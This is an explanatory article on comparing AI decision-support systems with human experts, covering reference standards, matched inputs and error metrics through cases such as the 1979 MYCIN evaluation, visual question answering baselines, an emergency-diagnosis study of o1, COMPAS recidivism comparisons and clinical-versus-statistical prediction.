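# Validating an AI decision-support system against human experts: matching the inputs and choosing the error metric

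## What is an expert baseline, and what is a system compared with?

An AI decision-support system is a program that gives advice, a measurement or a forecast to a person making a decision. It might suggest a drug to a doctor, predict a storm's track for a forecaster, or estimate for a judge the risk that a defendant will offend again. People who rely on such a program need to know how good its answers are, but they can rarely judge this from a score alone. A program that gets 65% of its cases right may be doing very well or very badly, depending on how hard the cases were.

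An expert baseline is the measured performance of qualified people on the same cases as the system. Comparing the system's score with it lets an evaluator tell whether 10% on a test is a strong result or a poor one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends human baselines for this purpose in its *Best Practice* guide for outside evaluators. Medicine and computer science each have their own names for the other parts of such a test.

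### A small example

Suppose a hospital wants to test a program that estimates an unborn baby's weight from an ultrasound examination. The hospital's obstetricians discuss a caesarean with the mother if the estimate is 4,000 grams or more. Each pregnancy is a case. The input is everything a participant can use on a case: the images, the mother's record, the instructions, the tools, the time allowed and any feedback. On the day before each birth, the hospital gives the program and an experienced sonographer the same input, and each estimates the baby's weight. The next day, a midwife weighs the baby.

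The reference standard is the answer that counts as right when someone scores the test. For medical tests, Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) define it in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a given condition. Mermel (2021) notes in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that AI researchers usually call it the ground truth. A test is a gold-standard comparison when the system and the experts answer the same fixed cases from matched inputs and are scored against the same reference standard.

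Here are six invented births, in grams.

| Case | Scale | Program | Sonographer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,100 | 3,150 | 3,300 |
| B | 3,400 | 3,350 | 3,200 |
| C | 3,700 | 3,750 | 3,900 |
| D | 3,900 | 3,950 | 4,100 |
| E | 4,100 | 4,050 | 4,300 |
| F | 4,400 | 3,750 | 4,200 |

An error metric is the rule that turns these columns into a score. If *a* is the answer and *r* the reference standard, the absolute error is |*a* − *r*|, the size of the miss regardless of direction. The squared error is (*a* − *r*)². The program misses by 50 grams five times and by 650 grams once, so its mean absolute error is 150 grams. The sonographer misses by 200 grams every time, which gives a worse mean absolute error of 200 grams. Squaring reverses the order because the program's 650-gram miss counts 169 times as much as each 50-gram miss. The program's mean squared error is 72,500, compared with 40,000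 for the sonographer.

The obstetrician, though, acts on a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of babies weighing 4,000 grams or more that a participant flags, and specificity is the share of lighter babies that the participant does not flag. The program flags one of the two heavy babies and none of the other four, so its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 100%. The sonographer flags both heavy babies but also baby D, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 75%. Six births are too few to conclude anything about either participant, but they show that someone who chose the metric after seeing the table could also choose which participant came out ahead.

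### Experts as competitors and experts as the source of the answer

In the example, the system is compared with the sonographer, and the scale gives the correct answer. Many fields have no equivalent of the scale, so an expert often supplies the correct answer too. *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance* (Miller, 2002), an editorial on a paper by George Hripcsak and Adam Wilcox, repeats their list of what experts can do in such a study: write down the correct answers in advance, grade other people's answers afterwards, or take the test themselves. The first two are ways of supplying the correct answer, while the third produces the expert baseline.

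Studies often use experts both as the baseline and as the source of the correct answers. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed nine comparisons of AI with clinicians. In one of them, Brinker and colleagues compared a neural network with 145 dermatologists from 12 German university hospitals on 100 images of skin lesions. Biopsies had confirmed the melanomas, but the answer for the harmless moles came from a consensus of experts, so dermatologists were scored partly against the judgment of their own profession. De Fauw and colleagues, who compared a system with eight clinicians on retinal scans, came closer to an independent standard by using later information from each patient's records to determine which referral would have been right.

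"Gold standard" is now used for both the expert baseline and the reference standard. The HTA Glossary, from the field of health technology assessment, lists it as a synonym for *reference standard*. Cohen and colleagues reserve it for a reference standard free of error, which would rule out nearly all expert opinion. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by the developers of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics, distinguishes what eventually turns out to be correct from what a human expert says is correct given the same information as the program, and allows the term for either. The overlap is understandable, because an expert is the best performer anyone knows of, and so the one to match, and is also the best authority on the answer where nothing better exists.

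When an expert's own answers serve as the labels, a system cannot score higher than that expert. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which a lead expert accepts or rejects solutions without knowing who produced them, or even that a machine is involved. Let *p*<sub>S</sub> be the share of the system's solutions that the lead expert accepts, and *p*<sub>E</sub> the share of the human expert's. Ordinary accuracy on a labelled data set is a special case in which the labels are the human expert's own answers and the lead expert accepts only solutions that agree with them. *p*<sub>E</sub> is then 1 by construction, so *p*<sub>S</sub> can at most equal it, and the system is marked wrong if it detects something the expert overlooked.

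Miller therefore recommends that evaluators first look for an external standard, such as a biopsy or an autopsy, or follow patients by protocol until a diagnosis meets criteria written in advance. He would have them turn to expert opinion only when that fails. He also doubts that experts consulted as experts will often admit that a case has no answer. A panel told only that a patient has fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain might settle on Lyme disease when the person who wrote the case had lupus in mind, although these findings don't support any specific diagnosis.

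MYCIN's developers counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be wrong. This seems a fair way to judge decisions made under uncertainty. If the program recommends drugs against the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory then grows a rare fifth one that no specialist would have expected, it is hard to call the advice wrong. Patient outcomes are also an unreliable test, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite a bad one. However, agreement with experts doesn't measure how often the program identified the bacteria correctly.

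Papers use the term "expert baseline" loosely. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, at least two experts attempt each task, and the baseline is the best of their attempts. This sets it above the typical expert's performance, and it rises as more experts try the task. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of understanding industrial machines, the baseline is a single expert who got 49 of 60 items exactly right. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a human baseline rather than an expert one, using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could outperform the median adult in that sample and still be useless to a cardiologist.

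The conditions experts work under matter as much as their qualifications. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns that people without enough time, tools or incentive produce an artificially low baseline. This makes a model seem more dangerous than it is in that field, and would make a decision-support product seem better than it is.

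### The MYCIN evaluation of 1979

MYCIN's developers learned that they needed a human baseline after running two evaluations without one. In an early study, five Stanford specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved just under 75% of it. The developers improved the program and repeated the study with ten specialists, half of them from other centres, but approval was again about 75%. They had wanted 90% before using MYCIN with real patients, but, as they recount in *The Problem of Evaluation*, nobody knew what a human specialist would have scored. The reviewers also knew they were grading a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

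The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979, first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*), dealt with both problems. The task was to choose drugs for infectious meningitis before the laboratory had identified the cause. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, under rules that allowed at most three viral cases and required at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The team had a detailed written summary of each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital course up to the point of treatment. MYCIN ran only on the information in these summaries, and the developers did not change it.

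Eight people at Stanford with no connection to the project received the same summaries: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. They could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. The treatment the county hospital had given served as a ninth human entry, but its inputs were not matched, because the physicians there had seen the patients and everyone else had only read about them.

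Eight specialists from outside Stanford, who had all published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. Each judge received the ten summaries, each with ten prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. The judges were asked to write down their own treatment first, then mark each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. This produced 800 judgements, 80 for each prescriber.

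| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
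| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65% was the highest score among the ten prescribers, though it would have looked like a failure in the earlier studies. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, and MYCIN led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. An analysis of variance (F = 3.29, p < 0.01) rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, which is not surprising because the group included a student who scored 30%. These results support the claim that MYCIN was comparable to the Stanford faculty, but not that it was better than the leading specialists.

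The last column uses a different reference standard, the germ that the laboratory eventually found, and this changes the ranking. The county hospital's physicians never missed a treatable pathogen, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. A prescriber judged only on coverage could score perfectly by giving every drug, just as flagging every baby as heavy yields a sensitivity of 100%. The judges' ratings had a different weakness, because a prescription needed the approval of five of the eight judges and an even split counted as a failure. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four judges chose penicillin, but the other four also wanted chloramphenicol and rejected the prescription, so the case is one of MYCIN's three failures.

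A later reanalysis by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. Letsinger also scored each judge's own treatments by the other judges' verdicts. The judges averaged about 70%, and four of the eight scored higher than the best of the ten prescribers. By this measure, MYCIN matched the Stanford specialists but fell short of the better half of the national panel. The developers suspected that part of the gap arose because judges could read the ten suggestions before committing to their own treatment.

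### The design in eight steps

The MYCIN study already contains most of a general protocol. Later reporting guidelines fill in the rest, including *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which provides a checklist for AI diagnostic tests.

1. State the claim. Write down what the system does, for whom, and whether it is supposed to match the experts, beat them or come within some margin of them. Cohen and colleagues cite a survey of 126 reports on diagnostic tests in leading journals, 88% of which contained no clear hypothesis.

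2. Fix the cases. Someone who does not know how the system works should choose them by written criteria, and the developers should not see them before the test.

3. Match the inputs. System and experts get the same content, instructions, answer format and tools, or the report lists every difference that remains.

4. Fix the reference standard. Look for one that does not depend on opinion. If experts must supply it, they should not be the experts who compete, and they should settle each answer without seeing what the system or its competitors answered.

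5. Choose the metric before seeing results, together with any cut-off, such as the 4,000 grams in the example. Preregistration makes the choice binding: the evaluators agree on their objectives and method, and record them, before they collect any data.

6. Recruit the experts. They need real qualifications for the task, no stake in the system, and enough time and incentive to do their best. *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes the time allowed and the resources available part of the minimum that a report must give.

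7. Score blind. Put all answers into one format, shuffle them, and apply one rule to everybody. In *FactoryBench* the expert's answers went through the same automatic grader as the models' answers, with the same partial credit. Where human judges do the grading, collect their own answers before they see anyone else's, which the MYCIN study asked for but could not enforce.

8. Analyse by case. Saralajew and colleagues send each task at random to either the system or the expert, so one side may draw the harder ones by luck. If both answer every case, a hard case is equally hard for both, and the analyst can set the two answers side by side. QUADAS-C, a tool for finding bias in studies that compare tests, covers both arrangements, as described in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*. Its users check whether the allocation was paired or random and whether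 the readers of one test were blind to the results of the other. A table by case also preserves what an average hides: in the ultrasound example, the program's whole deficit on squared error comes from baby F.

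## What does it take for a system and an expert to receive the same input?

Inputs are matched when they are the same in every respect that could change the answer, and sending both sides the same file matches only some of these respects. In the ultrasound example, the hospital gave the program and the sonographer the same images and record, but the program reads every pixel in the file, while the sonographer sees what her eyes can pick out on a screen that may be small or badly lit. She may also have estimated thousands of weights and learned after each birth how far off she was, while the developers may have tuned the program on images from a different machine.

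| What must match | How it can differ although both sides have "the same case" |
|---|---|
| Cases | The expert answers only a sample of them, or the system met some of them in training |
| Content | The expert meets the patient, and the system reads a summary that someone wrote afterwards |
| Format and resolution | One side has the full-resolution file, the other a small picture on a laptop |
| Instructions and practice | One side gets worked examples, or knows how its answers will be scored, and the other gets a bare question |
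| Answer options | One side picks from a list and the other writes freely, or one may name ten diagnoses and the other three |
| Tools | Only one side has a search engine, a calculator or a textbook |
| Time | One side has seconds and the other hours, or nobody sets a limit but the expert has no reason to linger |
| Feedback | One side learns the right answer after each case |

Some of these conditions matter far more than others, and it is hard to guess which. Several research groups have measured the effect of changing one condition while keeping the cases the same.

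### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A low score may mean that a participant lacks the ability, or that something about the test kept the participant from showing it.

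Firestone discusses pictures that engineers have altered so slightly that a person notices nothing but a program calls a bus an ostrich. People pass this test partly because their eyes are too coarse to register the change, so their success doesn't prove that people understand pictures and programs don't. Firestone suggests several ways to make such comparisons "species-fair". An evaluator can give the machine the human's limits, give the human the machine's, or adapt the task to each so that the test reveals what both can do.

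The system and the expert have to be able to get the same information out of the input, even if this requires presenting it differently to each. Identical files can therefore be the wrong goal. A radiologist who receives a scan as a table of pixel values has the same data as the program but can't interpret it.

An evaluator also has to decide whether to measure what the experts can do or how they perform in their usual working conditions. If the claim is that a program reads scans better than radiologists can, the radiologists should have a good monitor, zoom, enough time and some practice with the answer form, because any handicap would make them look less able than they are. If the claim is only that the program would do better than the hospital does now, the evaluator can fairly test the radiologists at the end of a shift with forty scans waiting. But the program's advantage in that test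 might disappear if the hospital hired another radiologist. Both tests are legitimate, as long as the report states which one was used.

It is easy to give a system and an expert different instructions and practice. Earlier studies had found that language models were less reliable than people at sentences with nested clauses, such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. Andrew Lampinen re-examined this result in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). The people had received instructions and training before the test, but the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt with much less material than the human training, they consistently outperformed the people. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may at first have done no better than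 chance on the hardest sentences.

In a test of a decision-support product, the system can easily have the advantage instead. The developers may have spent weeks refining the prompt, while the clinician first sees the answer form at the test. Giving the clinician a few unscored practice cases would remove most of this difference.

### Four ways of looking at the same picture

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) contains the most thorough measurement of viewing conditions. In visual question answering (VQA), a program receives an image and a question about it. The researchers, at the California Institute of Technology, drew 96 items from each of ten existing benchmarks, 960 in all, and reduced each item to two possible answers. The 153 participants, all adults fluent in English, gave 35,136 answers. They were not experts, so the study provides a human baseline rather than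 an expert one, but the problem is not specific to laypeople.

The researchers showed the image either for 80 milliseconds, too short for most eye movements, or until the participant chose to move on. They showed the question either only after the image or both before and after it. A patterned mask followed every image so that participants could not use an afterimage.

| Condition | Image on screen | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
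|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | As long as wanted | After the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | As long as wanted | Before the image | 81.0% |

Twenty AI models answered the same 960 items. Thirteen beat the people who glimpsed the image, but only six beat the people who read the question first and took their time. Seven models were therefore above or below human level depending on how the researchers showed people the images. On RealWorldQA, one of the ten benchmarks, the best and worst viewing conditions were 24.4 points apart. Knowing the question in advance helped people by 5.2 points with unlimited viewing time, but by only 1.8 points with 80 milliseconds.

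Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition because it is closest to how evaluators test these models and it produced the most agreement among participants. It matches most recent models better, since they process the question together with the image. An older type, the dual encoder, turns the image into numbers before it receives the question, which is more like looking at a picture without knowing the question.

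Guided search is still not the best people can do. Participants looked at the self-paced images for a median of about two seconds, depending on the condition, and couldn't zoom in. Of the items that the eleven strongest models of the newer type got right and people under guided search got wrong, 76% came from three benchmarks that make up only 30% of the test, V\*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA. Kang and colleagues suspect that some of the details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. V\*'s creators had reported a human accuracy of 98.95%, against 60.6% here under guided search. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different numbers of items and different answer formats, but it seems unlikely that such a large gap reflects what people are able to see in a photograph.

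For tests that depend on fine detail, Kang and colleagues advise evaluators to allow zoom or full resolution, or else to label the human score as limited by the display. In a hospital, this would mean letting radiologists use their ordinary viewer, with its zoom and contrast controls, instead of pasting scans into an online questionnaire. Models can also lose accuracy when they receive less detail. When the researchers had one model, Qwen2.5-7B, divide each image into 16 pieces instead of 1,280, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. An evaluator who shrinks images to save money may therefore lower the system's score without knowing it.

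Other differences mattered little. Showing the image 6.7 inches wide instead of 2.5 inches raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and doubling the length of the mask had no detectable effect.

Readers of published benchmarks usually can't tell under what conditions people were tested. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced VQA benchmarks. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 had one but didn't state how many people took part. One report mentioned a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. The researchers call this a gap in documentation, because the original studies may have been well run even though nobody can reconstruct them.

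### Answer options and lucky guesses

The number of answer options greatly affects scores, mostly because a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer options. Kang and colleagues had a separate group of 33 people answer 192 of the items with all their original options, usually four. Under guided search, accuracy on these items was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the full list.

A simple model shows how much of this drop is guessing. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. The expected accuracy is then

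*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives *k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

With two options, *c* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.47. With the full list, *c* is about 0.25 and *k* is 0.44. People knew almost as much in the second test as in the first, and most of their 16-point drop came from making fewer lucky guesses. So a system that picks between two answers would appear much more accurate than an equally good expert who picks among four.

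Correcting for guessing is crude, since people can often rule out one option without knowing the answer, so it is a poor substitute for giving the system and the expert the same list of options. When the answer is free text, both need the same length limit, because a longer list of diagnoses is more likely to contain the right one.

### One emergency record for a model and two physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April, matched the content of the inputs more closely than most medical comparisons do. One of their experiments used the cases of 76 patients chosen at random from those admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It compared two OpenAI language models, o1 and GPT-4o, with two internal medicine attending physicians (fully qualified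 senior doctors).

In the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave models and physicians the same text, copied from the electronic record as it stood at three moments. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor, the record held the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. After the emergency physician's evaluation, it held the history, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the physician's reasoning. At admission, it held the notes of the ward or intensive care team. The text was not tidied the way teaching cases are. Models and physicians used only this text, and the researchers kept at most five diagnoses from each answer.

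Two other attending physicians had already read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists on a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
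| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right or nearly right for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. One likely reason is that the input had changed. The admission notes include the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so every participant was reading a colleague's opinion of what was wrong. An evaluator who wants to test diagnosis rather than agreement with a good colleague should give more weight to the triage results.

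Language models and doctors write differently, so Brodeur and colleagues reformatted the lists of diagnoses so that graders would not know who had written them. They used a script to extract the individual diagnoses from each answer. A second language model, running on their own computers, spelled out abbreviations such as "PE" for pulmonary embolism. They then put the diagnoses into a plain ranked list. An emergency physician compared 100 of the lists with their originals and found one in which the reformatting had changed the meaning by turning diagnoses into follow-up tests.

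To test the blinding, the graders also guessed whether a human or an AI had produced each list. One answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and guessed correctly 15.2% of the time, while the other did so 94.4% and 3.1% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, and for most lists it clearly did. But if these are shares of all the lists, the first grader guessed on only 16.4% of them and was right more than nine times out of ten, so about one list in seven still had something in it that revealed its source. Repeating the comparison without those lists would show whether this affected the results. The grading was also rather noisy, as the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time before they discussed their differences.

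In Firestone's terms, this experiment put the humans under the machine's limits. Doctors normally see how ill a patient looks and hear how much distress they are in, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that their results cover text alone. The design deliberately excludes private information, meaning what a doctor learns at the bedside and never writes down. This makes the experiment a fair test of how well o1 and two internists can diagnose from a chart, but weaker evidence about emergency medicine, where much of the work is deciding who needs treatment first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that described the model as outperforming doctors in emergency room decisions. He noted that the participants had given second opinions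 on a diagnosis and had managed no patients in real time.

The scores are also out of date. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it with newer models. Kang and colleagues already tested one from OpenAI's GPT-6 family. Another team could run the same experiment on a current model with little change, if the records stay private. The answers to published cases may be in a model's training data, which would give the model an input the physicians never had. In a separate experiment on 143 published cases, Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's accuracy on cases from before and after the end of its training data. Accuracy was 79.8% before and 73.5% after. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.59), but with so few later cases, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

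### Tools and background reading

Giving experts the same tools as the system doesn't ensure that they can use them well. Brodeur and colleagues reuse results from an earlier study in which 50 physicians worked through unpublished diagnostic cases. Physicians with ordinary resources, such as internet search, had a median score of 74%. Those who could also consult GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so access to the model barely helped the physicians. If an evaluation compares a system with experts who use AI, the experts need practice with the AI first.

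Closed-book tests, in which experts work from memory, are the other extreme. Microsoft's 2025 study of its diagnostic system DxO tested physicians this way. Few specialists practise like that, so the open-book MYCIN evaluation was probably closer to normal practice.

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), most of them at the data company Scale AI, directly tested how background reading affects the answers of models and experts. Their benchmark contains 405 questions about the outcomes of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers that appeared after March 2025. For each question, specialists wrote down the background knowledge that would help someone answer it. The researchers tested 15 models with and without this text. A separate group of experts, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields, first without the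 text and then with it.

The text made almost no difference to the experts. Their accuracy rose from 20.25% to 20.99%, or three more correct answers out of 405, one in each of the three sciences. The models gained about 3 points on average, which is enough to change how many of the 15 models outscore the experts, based on a count from the published scores.

| | Experts without the text | Experts with the text |
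|---|---|---|
| Models without the text | 6 models ahead | 5 models ahead |
| Models with the text | 11 models ahead | 10 models ahead |

The counts are 6 and 10 when the models and the experts receive the same input. Someone could favor the models by giving the text only to them and reporting 11, or favor the experts by giving it only to them and reporting 5. The exact counts mean little, because several of these models are within a point of the experts and many of them vary by more than that between repeated runs. Even so, giving the text to only one side skews the comparison.

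The experts' results don't establish whether they need the background, because each expert had already committed to an answer before seeing it, whereas the models were tested separately under each condition. In an example from Sehwag and colleagues, a physicist estimates a ratio from a particle-collision experiment as 0.4, reads the background text, and gives the same answer with nearly the same reasoning. People are often reluctant to revise an answer they have just defended in writing. Giving the text to half the experts from the start would distinguish this reluctance from a true lack of benefit.

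The same example suggests that the experts, unlike the models, could consult the literature, since the physicist cites earlier papers and even specific figure numbers. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search for the models because a model might otherwise have found the paper containing the answer. An expert with a browser could have found it too, although a score of 20% suggests that this rarely happened. When the answer is online, giving both sides the same closed collection of older papers would make the comparison cleaner.

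It did help to ask models and experts the same question about how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they rated as impossible to predict and about 80% on those they rated as very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Someone planning an experiment would learn more from these experts than from a model with the same average accuracy, because the experts could tell which of their predictions to trust. That may no longer hold for current systems, since Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard lists the same 15 models, the newest from December 2025.

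### Feedback and extra facts in predicting reoffending

Judges in parts of the United States use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it against people in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited participants online and showed them short descriptions of real defendants, with each person's age, sex and criminal record. After each prediction, the participants learned whether they had been right. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, even though they had no particular expertise and knew only a few facts about each defendant. Many readers took this as evidence that the program was little use to courts.

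Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). To match the answer formats, they restricted the programs to the same 30-point probability scale that the participants used. They got nearly the same result as the original experiment when they used its data and gave participants the same feedback. Participants were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%, while a simple statistical model that the researchers fitted reached 68%. Removing the feedback lowered participants' accuracy on these data only slightly, to 62%.

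The result changed when the researchers used three other datasets, and the algorithms outperformed people on all of them. The gap was especially large when participants received no feedback. The algorithms also outperformed them when the descriptions included a longer list of risk factors, which the original experiment had left out.

Feedback probably helps because it teaches people how common reoffending is. A participant who keeps wrongly predicting new crimes will soon predict fewer of them. An algorithm has already learned this frequency from its training data, so feedback arguably makes the comparison fairer by giving people some of the same information. But the test without feedback is more relevant to a court deciding whether to use such a program, because judges may not find out what became of a defendant until years later, if ever.

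With the longer descriptions, people and the algorithm both had the extra facts, so their inputs nominally matched. But a statistical model can weigh many factors at once and apply the same weights to every defendant, which people find hard. This is an advantage of the algorithm, and an evaluator who shortens the case file until people can keep up will hide it. Dressel and Farid's short descriptions are a good test of whether laypeople can match COMPAS with very little information. A judge normally has a much more detailed file, so a test for the courtroom should use one too.

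## What if the expert knows things the system cannot be given?

Experts often know more about a case than anyone has put into its file. A doctor notices how pale a patient is, and a judge watches a defendant answer questions. This private information makes fully matched inputs impossible. An evaluator can withhold it from the expert, convert it into a form the system can use, or test the expert both with and without it, and each design supports different conclusions.

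| Design | If the system does better | If the expert does better |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold it from the expert | The system makes better use of the shared input, but the expert might still win with everything at hand | The expert would probably win in practice too, having won with a handicap |
| Convert it for the system | The system makes better use of the converted information, as long as someone keeps converting it | Either the expert uses the information better, or the conversion lost part of it |
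| Test the expert with and without it | If the system leads both times, the extra information is not enough to close the gap | If the expert leads only with it, the extra information probably explains the lead |

### Hip patients without their X-rays

Orthopaedic surgeons normally look at a patient's X-ray or MRI scan themselves. *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment* (Long, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested an AI system, Hip-Agent, on 74 past patients of a hospital in Kaili, China, and withheld the images from both the system and the 15 physicians it was compared with. Hip-Agent is a language-model system that looks up passages in orthopaedic guidelines and articles before it answers. It and the physicians worked from the same written summaries, which contained the history, the examination findings and a description of the images from the radiologist's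 report. The researchers removed anything from the summaries that named the diagnosis or revealed the later treatment. Three other senior consultants had already settled each diagnosis from the full record, including the images and the follow-up.

| Cases | Hip-Agent | 5 consultants | 10 residents and fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (36) | 94.4% | 97.8% | 80.6% |
| Moderate (25) | 92.0% | 95.2% | 67.6% |
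| Complex (13) | 46.2% | 84.6% | 65.4% |
| All (74) | 85.1% | 94.6% | 73.5% |

Withholding information usually handicaps the expert. The consultants beat Hip-Agent without seeing any images, so they would probably beat it with the images too. It is harder to tell whether Hip-Agent's lead over the residents and fellows (p = 0.029) would hold in a clinic. These trainees might do better if they could see the X-ray, but they might do worse if they had to read it themselves, because they could miss findings that the radiologist's description had pointed out.

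Hip-Agent got only 6 of the 13 complex cases right. The panel's definition of "complex" included cases in which the symptoms and the imaging disagreed, which is when a surgeon would probably most want to see the scan. With so few complex cases, the 95% confidence interval for Hip-Agent's accuracy on them runs from 15% to 78%. Long and colleagues also warn that the reference diagnoses may partly reflect what specialists had written in the records, which would inflate the consultants' measured accuracy. Since no physician used Hip-Agent to reach a diagnosis, they don't claim that it improves anyone's diagnoses.

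The same summaries illustrate conversion. Hip-Agent's language model handles only text, so it could use the images only because a radiologist had described them in writing. Part of Hip-Agent's score therefore reflects the radiologist's work, and a hospital that relied on Hip-Agent in this form would still need a radiologist.

### Clinicians who had more information than the formula

The case for giving both sides the same data goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. He separated the facts about a person from the method of combining them, which clinicians do in their heads and formulas do by a fixed rule. If the clinician has an interview and the formula doesn't, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from the interview or from the method of combining the facts.

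On this view, a formula can use even an impression if someone records it as a rating. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study by Wittman that did this for patients with schizophrenia who were about to receive electroshock therapy. The scale had 30 items, rated from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination, and some were highly interpretive judgments of character. Clinicians had to supply the ratings, but combining them by formula, with rough weights, correctly predicted the outcome category for about 81% of the 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff in conference (averages weighted by the size of each outcome group).

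Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions of health or behaviour with those of a formula. They excluded studies in which each side had information the other lacked, but kept those in which one side had everything the other had and more. In most of the 136, the clinicians had more information than the formula, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly even.

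Grove and Meehl argue that these comparisons are still informative because the bias is known to favor the clinician. A clinician's extra information may explain a win, but it can't explain a loss or a draw. Grove and Meehl suspect that the clinicians' eight wins came from a combination of chance and this extra information.

Their clearest example is a 1943 study in which Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted freshmen's grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and notes from a preliminary interviewer. They then interviewed the student. The counsellors predicted grades about as well as the equation for women and significantly worse for men.

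The 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did worse relative to mechanical methods when the data included a clinical interview.

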